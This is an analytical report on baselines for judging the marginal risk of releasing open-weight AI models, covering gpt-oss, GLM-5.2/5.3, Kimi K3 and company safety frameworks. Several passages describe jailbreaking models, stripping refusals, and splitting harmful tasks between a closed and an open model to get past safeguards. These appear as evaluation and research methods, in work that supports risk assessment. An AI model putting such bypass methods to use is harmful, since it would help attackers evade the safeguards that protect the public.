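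Refusals matter less on harmless proxy tests. Wallace and colleagues saw gpt-oss refuse often only on the Gryphon questions. The rival models refused some of those too, so the team used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) and resampled answers until the models complied. This is better than counting refusals as wrong answers, but it may not bring out everything a model knows. When CAISI used public jailbreaks on GLM-5.2, its answers often became less detailed. The jailbroken rivals' Gryphon scores may therefore still be too low, which would again overstate how much gpt-oss added.

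A helpful-only version of the rival avoids the problem, and the assessor may not have to make one because many are already published. Testing a published version requires no training, and a low-effort attacker would use one too. For the tested model, METR asked OpenAI to show which failures were refusals, and OpenAI published scores for a version of gpt-oss with only its refusals removed. With three scores for each model (as released, without refusals, and fully tuned), a reader could see how much of the gap each change explains.

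Refusals also affect rankings among the rival models. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Ranking models as released on hazardous biology would therefore partly measure how strict each company had been about refusals. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2's refusals depended on the kind of request. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of its ten exploit-development tasks.

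### A baseline made from several models

OpenAI's comparison supports the claim that on most tests, at least one existing open-weight model comes close to gpt-oss. Readers can easily take this to mean that a single existing model comes close on most tests, which may not be true if the model that comes close varies from test to test.

In this invented case, three existing models each have one strength, and a new model is fairly good at everything:

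| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model A | 70 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Existing model B | 40 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Existing model C | 40 | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Best score on each test | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| New model | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The new model scores 5 points below the best existing score on each test, so a developer could report that it adds nothing. But its average score is 15 points higher than that of any single existing model.

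The right comparison depends on whether attackers would switch between models. Suppose an operation has three steps, one for each skill, and a model's test score on a skill is its chance of success at that step. An attacker who uses one existing model throughout succeeds 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 11% of the time, and one who uses the new model throughout succeeds 0.65³ = 27% of the time. An attacker who uses the best existing model at each step already succeeds 0.7³ = 34% of the time, so they gain nothing from the release.

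Someone who asks written questions can easily switch between the three models, since all are free. But the attacker has to know which model is good at what, and a novice probably doesn't. Switching is also difficult when a single model has to carry out a long task that requires all the skills at once, such as an attack on a computer network. The combined baseline is therefore reasonable for a skilled attacker working by hand and too high for a novice or an automated agent. Luck also inflates it somewhat, as it does any highest score.

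The gpt-oss study lies between these cases. Kimi K2 was the nearest named rival on tacit knowledge and DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA, while all three rivals were level with gpt-oss on the Gryphon questions. Readers who want to know whether any one rival matched gpt-oss on every test have to compare the scores themselves. A developer can make that easy by reporting both the gap to the best rival score on each test and the gap to the single rival with the best average.

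CAISI avoids the composite by fitting one ability score for each model, using a method that educational testers developed for exams. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each test item j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On this measure, the new model in the invented case would come first even though it leads on no single test. The measure can be misleading for judging risk, because a model that was unusually good at one dangerous skill and ordinary elsewhere would get an ordinary score. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, for example, CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also fitted a separate cybersecurity scale. GLM-5.2 was similar to a closed model from December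 2025 on the overall scale and to one from February 2026 on the cybersecurity scale.

### Which baselines assessors named in 2026

Few developers of open-weight models publish the tests that a matched comparison would need. In a RAND review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and miss risks specific to open-weight ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" instead. They also checked 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026 against four criteria, PE1 to PE4. One family met all four, and most met none.

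In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab's study of Inkling is another example of such testing. When a developer skips these tests, later developers have no worst-case score for its model to compare with. If a government institute fine-tuned the leading open-weight model and published the results, every later developer could use them for comparison.

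Government testers have not done this, at least in the evaluations below. They and the developers named quite different baselines:

| Assessment | Open-weight comparison models | Other baselines | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None in the table of scores | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, all closed | None reported |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all closed | None |
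| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Leading closed American models | None reported |
| Thinking Machines Lab on Inkling, 2026 | Existing open-weight models | None as its main test | Its own model |
| Reflection AI on Beam, 2026 | 12 open models | Human experts | None reported |

CAISI's reports, which are not release decisions, have the stated aim of assessing a model and comparing it with past frontier models from the United States and China. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but this is little help in judging what the model added for attackers, because attackers can't download the frontier models. The useful comparison would have been with the best open-weight model of April 2026. CAISI did call V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but that leaves out American open-weight models such as gpt-oss.

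When evaluating GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, the testers switched off the filters that companies run around their closed models, to measure what those models could do. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left the refusals trained into every model in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. These evaluations compare models as released and do not account for tuning of the open or closed models.

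The Kimi K3 assessment shows how much the choice of baseline matters, because UK AISI and CAISI compared the model with both the newest closed models and GLM-5.2, the best existing open-weight model. Their main finding is that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below" the newest closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. By these measures, publishing the weights of Kimi K3 would raise the best open-weight result by more than half on the network attack and by about a third on ExploitBench.

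Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, so the result doesn't carry over directly to real companies. The assessment also doesn't measure the gap between the two models with matched tuning, which might have helped GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 by different amounts. But the testers published before the planned release date for the weights, when the comparison could still have informed the decision.

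The ExploitBench figures also show why an assessor should rerun the baseline instead of copying an earlier score. In its own report earlier in July, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Kimi K3 leads that score by nearly 11 points and the score from the joint assessment by 8. The two assessments may have used different settings.

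## Closed frontier models as the baseline

An assessor can have two reasons for comparing an open-weight model with a closed one. If attackers already get help from the closed model through its owner's website, its score estimates what they can do today. If the owner has already judged how dangerous the closed model is, its score marks a known level of risk. OpenAI used its closed model o3 for both purposes and reported that its fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3.

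### gpt-oss against o3

For the biology tests, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 as the baseline. They described it as an upper-bound proxy for what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking ones. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above the baseline on tacit knowledge and below it on the other three main tests. On SecureBio's four tests, the two models averaged about the same.

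For cybersecurity, the team used the o3 version available to customers because it refused only 0.7% of the time. On a pass-or-fail test with one attempt per task, removing those refusals could have raised o3's score by at most 0.7 percentage points, much less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss beat o3 on the capture-the-flag challenges. The team tried several other ways to improve gpt-oss's performance, but none raised its score by more than four points or would have brought it up to o3's level. In the five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints.

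Most of gpt-oss's failures on the cyber tests came from weak general skills, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and dropping a promising approach too soon. Extra training on security puzzles was therefore unlikely to close the gap with o3. But developers try to improve these skills in every new model, so a later open-weight release could do so without malicious fine-tuning.

### What attackers can get from a closed model

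Attackers get the deployed version of a closed model, which refuses some requests, rather than the helpful-only version. They use it through accounts that the company can monitor and close. In the invented example used earlier, the tuned model scored 60, while the closed model scored 66 without refusals and 12 as deployed. A critic could report a very large marginal risk by comparing the tuned model with the deployed version, and a developer could report none by comparing it with the helpful-only version.

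Neither gap shows what the release would add for an attacker. Someone who can't get an answer from the closed model will turn to the best open-weight model already available. If j is the share of questions on which the attacker gets past the closed model's safeguards, H is that model's score without refusals, and B is the best existing open-weight model's score, then roughly

attacker's baseline = j × H + (1 − j) × B

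Suppose B is 40, so the new release, at 60, is a real advance among open-weight models. An attacker who gets past the safeguards on 20% of questions has a baseline of about 45, and the release adds about 15 points. The release adds less as that rate rises, and nothing from about 77% upward. At 90%, for example, the baseline is about 63. If B were 60 or more, the closed model would not matter, because attackers could already download an equally good model.

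By this formula, a release that scores above the helpful-only baseline H almost certainly gives attackers something new. But H is only an upper bound on the attacker's baseline, so a release that scores below it may still score well above what attackers can reach without the release. To show that a release adds little, an assessor needs a baseline that attackers certainly have, such as an existing open-weight model. OpenAI's comparison with the three open-weight rivals is therefore much more useful than its comparison with o3 as evidence of what attackers already had.

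The value of j varies a lot between models. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple ways of getting around the safeguards on Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 worked 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. They also tested only simple techniques, and a skilled attacker with plenty of time would probably do better against Claude. But if the result is roughly right, a helpful-only Claude would be a very misleading measure of what an unskilled attacker can get.

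Monitoring lowers the attacker's baseline further when a task takes many steps. Suppose an operation needs ten requests, and each has a 10% chance of getting the account closed. Only about 35% of attackers would finish on one account. Opening another account gives the company another chance to notice them and perhaps identify them. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to close, so a test of single questions understates the difference between open and closed access.

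An open-weight release can also give defenders a good deal more than the closed model as deployed. After the attack on its servers, Hugging Face fell back on GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

### Combining a closed model with an open one

Attackers can use a closed model without getting past its safeguards. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A person can give the hard part to a capable closed model, which has no reason to refuse, and the easy part to a weaker open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

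They tested this with 100 programming exercises and three security flaws for each, which made 300 tasks. A model, or a pair of models, had to write code that did the job but contained the flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. Anthropic's closed model Claude 3 Opus scored 0% by itself, because the Claude models nearly always refused. Some of the open-weight models did better alone, and all of them did better with Claude's help:

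| Open-weight model | Best score alone | Score with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The researchers emphasise the pair of Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus, which succeeded 43% of the time when neither model managed more than about 3% alone. This exaggerates how much the closed model helped attackers, since two other open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, succeeded about a quarter of the time on their own. The best pair succeeded 50% of the time, roughly double the 25% for the best open-weight model alone.

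The choice of open-weight model mattered more than the choice of closed model. Llama 2 70B scored 43% with Opus and 39% with the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku, a difference within the margin of error. Llama 2 13B scored only 4% with Opus. An assessor who tested the two Llama models alone would have found a difference of only 3 points.

A new open-weight release can add risk by making closed models more useful to attackers, and a test of the release alone would miss this. The assessor could pair the new model with a closed model, as customers get it, then pair the best existing open-weight model with the same closed model and compare the results. Wallace and colleagues did not test gpt-oss this way, though they say combining it with other models is one method that might have raised its scores.

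Jones and colleagues' experiment has clear limits. Claude 3 Opus wrote the exercises and the flaws, no security expert checked GPT-4's marking, and the models are now old. But marking errors can't easily explain so large an effect, so the result is a reason to think that the closed model as deployed sets the baseline too low.

Helpful-only o3 should usually beat such a pair because it can do both the hard part and the harmful part itself. It isn't a guaranteed upper bound, though, because an open-weight model may be better at some part of the task. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss further on biology, while the o3 it used for comparison was just a version that did not refuse.

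In cybersecurity, OpenAI used its ordinary closed model as the baseline because that model hardly ever refused, but this shortcut would no longer work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained for security work. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber did better than Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra attempted without refusing, so the gap between them reflects skill as well as refusals. Assessors should test Astra with its safeguards on to learn what ordinary customers can get, and GPT-6 Cyber to learn how capable OpenAI's technology is.

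### What "below o3" was worth

OpenAI also used o3 to judge gpt-oss under its Preparedness Framework. It had judged o3 to be below the framework's High level, and the tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3 overall, so gpt-oss was presumably below High as well. This argument doesn't depend on what attackers could get from o3, and a helpful-only o3 is the right version to use for it. The level concerns what a model can do, and refusals would hide some of that.

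The argument holds only if OpenAI was right that o3 was below High. As METR's review showed, outsiders can't check the criteria, and o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. It is also unclear how far below High o3 was. Wallace and colleagues needed a reference model that OpenAI had judged below High, and o3 was one. ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed model, would not have worked because OpenAI had begun treating it as High in biology shortly before releasing gpt-oss. If gpt-oss had scored lower than ChatGPT Agent, it could still have been High.

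The biology results behind "below o3" are also mixed, since gpt-oss was slightly ahead on one test and about level on SecureBio's four. Given the margins of error, the two models could be equally capable. Equal capability would still support the argument if o3 was well below the High threshold, but it might not if o3 was just under it.

A closed model's rating may also not apply to an open one. If open-weight models need lower danger thresholds, as Tse and colleagues argue, a capability acceptable in o3 might not be acceptable in an open-weight model with the same scores.

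The argument was stronger in cybersecurity. OpenAI considered both o3 and ChatGPT Agent well below High, and neither o3 nor gpt-oss could get through even the easier simulated networks without hints. Because both models failed at something an attacker would need to do, the conclusion would still have been valid if gpt-oss had scored a little above o3.

### What "below the frontier" is worth now

The same kind of comparison is much less reassuring when the closed model is dangerous. *OpenAI's Astra Crosses 'Critical' Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. The rating applies when a model can independently find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-defended systems. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*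 reports that OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber in November. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

If an open-weight model scores below a closed one on a fair test, the most that an assessor can conclude depends on the closed model's rating:

| Closed model | OpenAI's cyber rating | What a lower score suggests about the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Below High | Also below High |
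| GPT-5.6 Cyber | High | High or below |
| GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Anything up to Critical |

On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target, GPT-5.6 Cyber scored 32.1% and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%. An open-weight model that scored 40% would be more than 8 points behind the best closed model but ahead of GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated High. Its developer could truthfully report that it was below the frontier, but a reader who knew the ratings would conclude that it was probably High.

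A more useful baseline would be the most capable closed model that its developer had rated below High. This baseline would stay the same when a company released a better model. It would be harder to use, because the company may have withdrawn the model by the time an outside assessor wants to test it, and the assessor would then have to rely on old scores. A model whose owner keeps a copy without safeguards available to testers may be a better choice.

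The ratings also depend on who assigns them. Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview and instead gave it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a major reason was the model's ability to turn software flaws into complete attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays sceptics' objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although its launch went quite differently. An open-weight model that matched both would look too dangerous to release if judged by Anthropic's decision, but not necessarily if judged by OpenAI's.

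GLM-5.3 was the first open-weight model to make comparison with closed frontier models a practical problem. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports Anthropic's ExploitBench results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410 (14%). The margin of error on the difference is more than 4 percentage points, so these results don't show that either model is better. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed entirely.

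By then, however, Anthropic and OpenAI had newer models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 was behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. By that comparison GLM-5.3 was below the frontier, but it was about as good at building exploits as a model that Anthropic had, five months earlier, considered too risky for general release.

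Mythos Preview's score was also a poor measure of what attackers already had, because only trusted defenders could use the model. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Two models with nearly the same score can therefore pose different risks if access to them differs. Anthropic's researchers then modified GLM-5.3 to refuse less and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

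### Scaling precautions to the distance from the frontier

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai proposed making a developer's precautions depend partly on how an open-weight release compares with the closed frontier. Tse and colleagues, who wrote the proposal for the two organisations, describe three levels:

| Release compared with closed frontier models | Precautions |
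|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive testing before release, an audit by a third party, and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About equal | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests, with the community and industry governing themselves |

Their main reason is that a release poses little marginal risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere. They also want to focus attention on the few releases that matter most and avoid burdening the many smaller projects that use open models. They list the benefits of openness at length, including outside scrutiny, research that needs direct access to the weights, and less dependence on a few companies.

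Another argument for the proposal, which they do not spell out, is that defenders can prepare while only a closed model has some ability. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 appeared. An open-weight release that went beyond every closed model would give defenders no such head start. A head start helps most where defenders can fix the weakness, as they often can in software, and do so in time. It is much harder to see how a few months' notice would help against a biological threat.

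Tse and colleagues say that most current evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models, so there may be little to base the comparison on. They note that even a good comparison at the time of release doesn't show how much harm people could do with the model after fine-tuning it. Developers should therefore test the model in the worst case, after adversarial fine-tuning, before releasing it, and test it again after any material change. Tse and colleagues also warn, as Wallace and colleagues do, that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases.

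They also sort models into green, yellow and red zones, so distance from the closed frontier doesn't decide everything. A model is green if its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes its refusals or maliciously fine-tunes it, and the developer may release the weights of a green model in full. For a yellow model, the developer should use a restricted or staged release. If a model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber risks, the developer should suspend the release, however far behind the closed frontier the model is.

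This only partly answers the objection that a model far below the frontier isn't necessarily safe. An assessor has to notice that a model has crossed a red line, and the simplified tests given to models well below the frontier may miss this. If the frontier is already Critical, a model can be well below it and still be dangerous. The approach is also partly circular, because a developer has to fine-tune a release and test it thoroughly to know that it is well below the frontier in the worst case, and the lowest level is supposed to save that work.

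The three levels also don't quite match their rationale, which concerns what people can already get. They compare a release with what closed models can do, which is different when access is restricted. Only approved customers can use GPT-6 Cyber, so an open-weight model that equalled it would give everyone else a new ability. Under the three levels, that release would call for standardised tests and shared guidance, and only the red lines would stop it. A developer could avoid the mismatch by comparing the release with closed models as the public gets them, to estimate what it adds, and with a closed model of known rating, to estimate how dangerous it is.

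The framework also gives no figure for "well below" and doesn't name the tests to use, and the choice of test can change which group a model falls into. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which was higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored lower than both on ExploitBench. The CyberGym result would put it in the group that needs the most intensive precautions, and the ExploitBench result in one of the other two. If Z.ai tested the closed models with safeguards on, refusals may also have lowered those models' scores and made GLM-5.3 look closer to the frontier, or further ahead of it, than it was.

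The clearest case for the objection is *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a separate assessment by Concordia AI, one of the framework's own sponsors. The testers compared an updated version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and the best open-weight models in all five areas tested, which included cyber, biological and chemical risks. It still beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help users find and exploit software flaws, though it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

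Its protection against misuse was weaker. When the testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External filters restored between 18 and 47 points, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave them off. Concordia AI concludes that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower deployment risk. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment, though Concordia AI says the company had no say over the findings. The testers used the model only through its interface, so the results don't show what fine-tuning could add.

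Z.ai has an interest in the proposal because it releases open-weight models. If its models usually trail the best closed ones, a rule that eases precautions as that gap widens will usually ease them for Z.ai. But the framework also calls for worst-case testing and stricter thresholds for open-weight models, both of which would take Z.ai time and money. Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release, in which selected security partners tested the model before the public got the weights, as an example of good practice. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts that testing period at two weeks and contrasts it with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most capable cyber models. After the two weeks, anyone could download GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence.

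Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 concerned a competitor's product, and treating open weights as inherently dangerous would favour Anthropic's way of distributing models. An assessor can allow for both interests by asking each side which version of the closed model it used and what scores its comparison is based on.

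## Safety frameworks that count rival models in the baseline

Concordia AI and Z.ai proposed in 2026 that developers scale their precautions to what rival models can do. Several companies had already included a comparison with rivals in their safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which abilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Some of these policies let a company take fewer precautions because of what a competitor has released.

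The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, reviewed its members' frameworks in 2025 and found that they typically use two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. A deployment threshold is the standard for judging whether a model with that ability is safe enough to release with the safeguards in place. A rival's model can keep a new model below the capability threshold, because attackers already have something similar, or reduce the safeguards a company requires for a model it agrees is dangerous.

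### The baseline each company names

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework in October 2025. At least six of them explicitly or implicitly compared their models with competitors' models.

Companies revise these documents often, so the table dates each wording. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but it still pointed readers to the April 2025 update when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the table uses the wording that Williams and colleagues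 quoted in October 2025, which the companies may have changed since.

| Company | Date of wording | Baseline for calling a model dangerous | How rival models count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical threats | OpenAI may relax safeguards if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | The best AI models of 2023, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Unstated for known ones | Anthropic may cite rivals' risks when it decides to go ahead, with extra disclosure and approval |
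| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Unstated in its clauses on rivals | It may relax the security of its weights if publicly available models have similar abilities and weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | The world without this particular model | A rival counts if it would make the same attack possible |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Currently available tools and information | Open-weight models are part of the baseline |
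| Amazon | February 2025 | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

OpenAI and Anthropic each judge whether a model is dangerous against a baseline from a fixed past year, and consider rival models only when deciding what precautions to take. A competitor's release can therefore change their precautions but can't remove a model's High rating. OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT but includes GPT-3, while Anthropic's 2023 baseline includes the more capable GPT-4. So capabilities that GPT-4 had and 2021 tools lacked count towards OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's, although the two thresholds concern different weapons and attackers.

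Microsoft's capability assessment considers the uplift a model provides over what is currently available, "including currently available open-weights models". The baseline therefore includes the best open-weight model at the time of the assessment, and if a better one came out a month later, Microsoft would find less uplift in the same model. Microsoft treats uplift as one factor in a wider judgement, so a small uplift does not decide the outcome by itself.

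Amazon's wording allows two very different results. Suppose people succeed at a task 10% of the time with internet search, 28% with the best open-weight model and 30% with Amazon's new model. The uplift is 20 percentage points if "existing tools" means search and similar tools, but only 2 points if it also includes open-weight models.

Google DeepMind's clause concerns protecting its model weights from theft. Google says that higher security has limited benefit if a thief could download an equally capable model, since stealing Google's would then gain them little. Google may also lower the recommended security if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google also said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025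 but still describes its recommendations as effective only if the whole field applies them.

### Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Meta sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario it has identified. A model reaches the critical threshold only if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". The Frontier Model Forum describes Meta's approach as looking for "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models.

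This is close to the question an open-weight developer must answer before it publishes. But a strict but-for test treats causes as all or nothing. Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance of happening within a year without the model and a 40% chance with it. The model quadruples the chance, but it is not strictly necessary because the scenario might have happened anyway. Meta could avoid this problem by asking how much the model raises the probability, but Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test.

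The test also fails when two models are equally good. If attackers can use either, removing one would not prevent the scenario, so neither is critical under the test, even though removing both would prevent it. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in negligence law. A worker has spent time in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that he would have fallen ill without it. Some courts would still hold every mine liable, because they have abandoned the but-for test for harms with several contributors. The researchers suggest that AI companies might face liability on the same reasoning, particularly if a company had recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

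Meta's release decisions also affect other companies' baselines. Meta weighs benefits when deciding how to release a model below the critical threshold, which makes lighter safeguards easier to justify. Any company whose framework counts rival models could then cite Meta's release as a reason to lighten its own safeguards.

### OpenAI's conditions for relaxing safeguards

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in a section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* headed "Marginal risk". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower than that summary suggests. It concerns the level of safeguards, and OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards if it:

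- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Taken literally, the condition about staying more protective gives OpenAI much more freedom to loosen safeguards on a closed model than to publish an open one. If the rival is an open-weight model whose refusals anyone can remove, nearly any filter on a closed model is more protective, so the condition allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI released its own weights, attackers could remove its model's refusals too, and the model would be no better protected than the rival. To meet the condition, OpenAI would need protection that survives fine-tuning, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

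The clause also applies when a competitor might "develop or release" a dangerous system. An unreleased system adds nothing to what attackers can use today, so OpenAI would have to rely on its condition about overall risk to rule out comparisons with one.

### What Anthropic's rewrite did to its clause on competitors

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, mentioned competitors only when describing an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic said it would loosen its own restrictions in such a case only in consultation with governments. A broader clause from October 2024 covered any developer that passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements "because the incremental increase in risk attributable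 to us would be small". It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

That clause was an exception to a promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped both the promise and the exception. Anthropic explains its reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. The old policy aimed to bring the absolute risk of Anthropic's own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but the risk to society depends on all developers. If a careful developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set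 the pace. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits itself only to the former.

Competitors now appear in an appendix that covers three situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
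- Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it can.
- A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

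The 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, while under the appendix a careful competitor can lead it to raise them. But Anthropic makes no commitment to delay if it has no clear lead and at least one competitor with a highly capable model has weak safeguards. The 2024 clause covered roughly the same case, and Anthropic can again go ahead, now without having to lower a formal requirement. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

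Anthropic has attached some procedural requirements to that freedom. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution is relatively small, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the decision. Williams and colleagues also quote clauses from five other companies, none of which requires this kind of approval.

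"Highly capable" refers to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that is dangerous only in biology would not trigger the appendix. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its current protections. An open-weight rival that helped people make such weapons would therefore not give Anthropic a stated reason to weaken its filters, though it might have under the 2024 clause.

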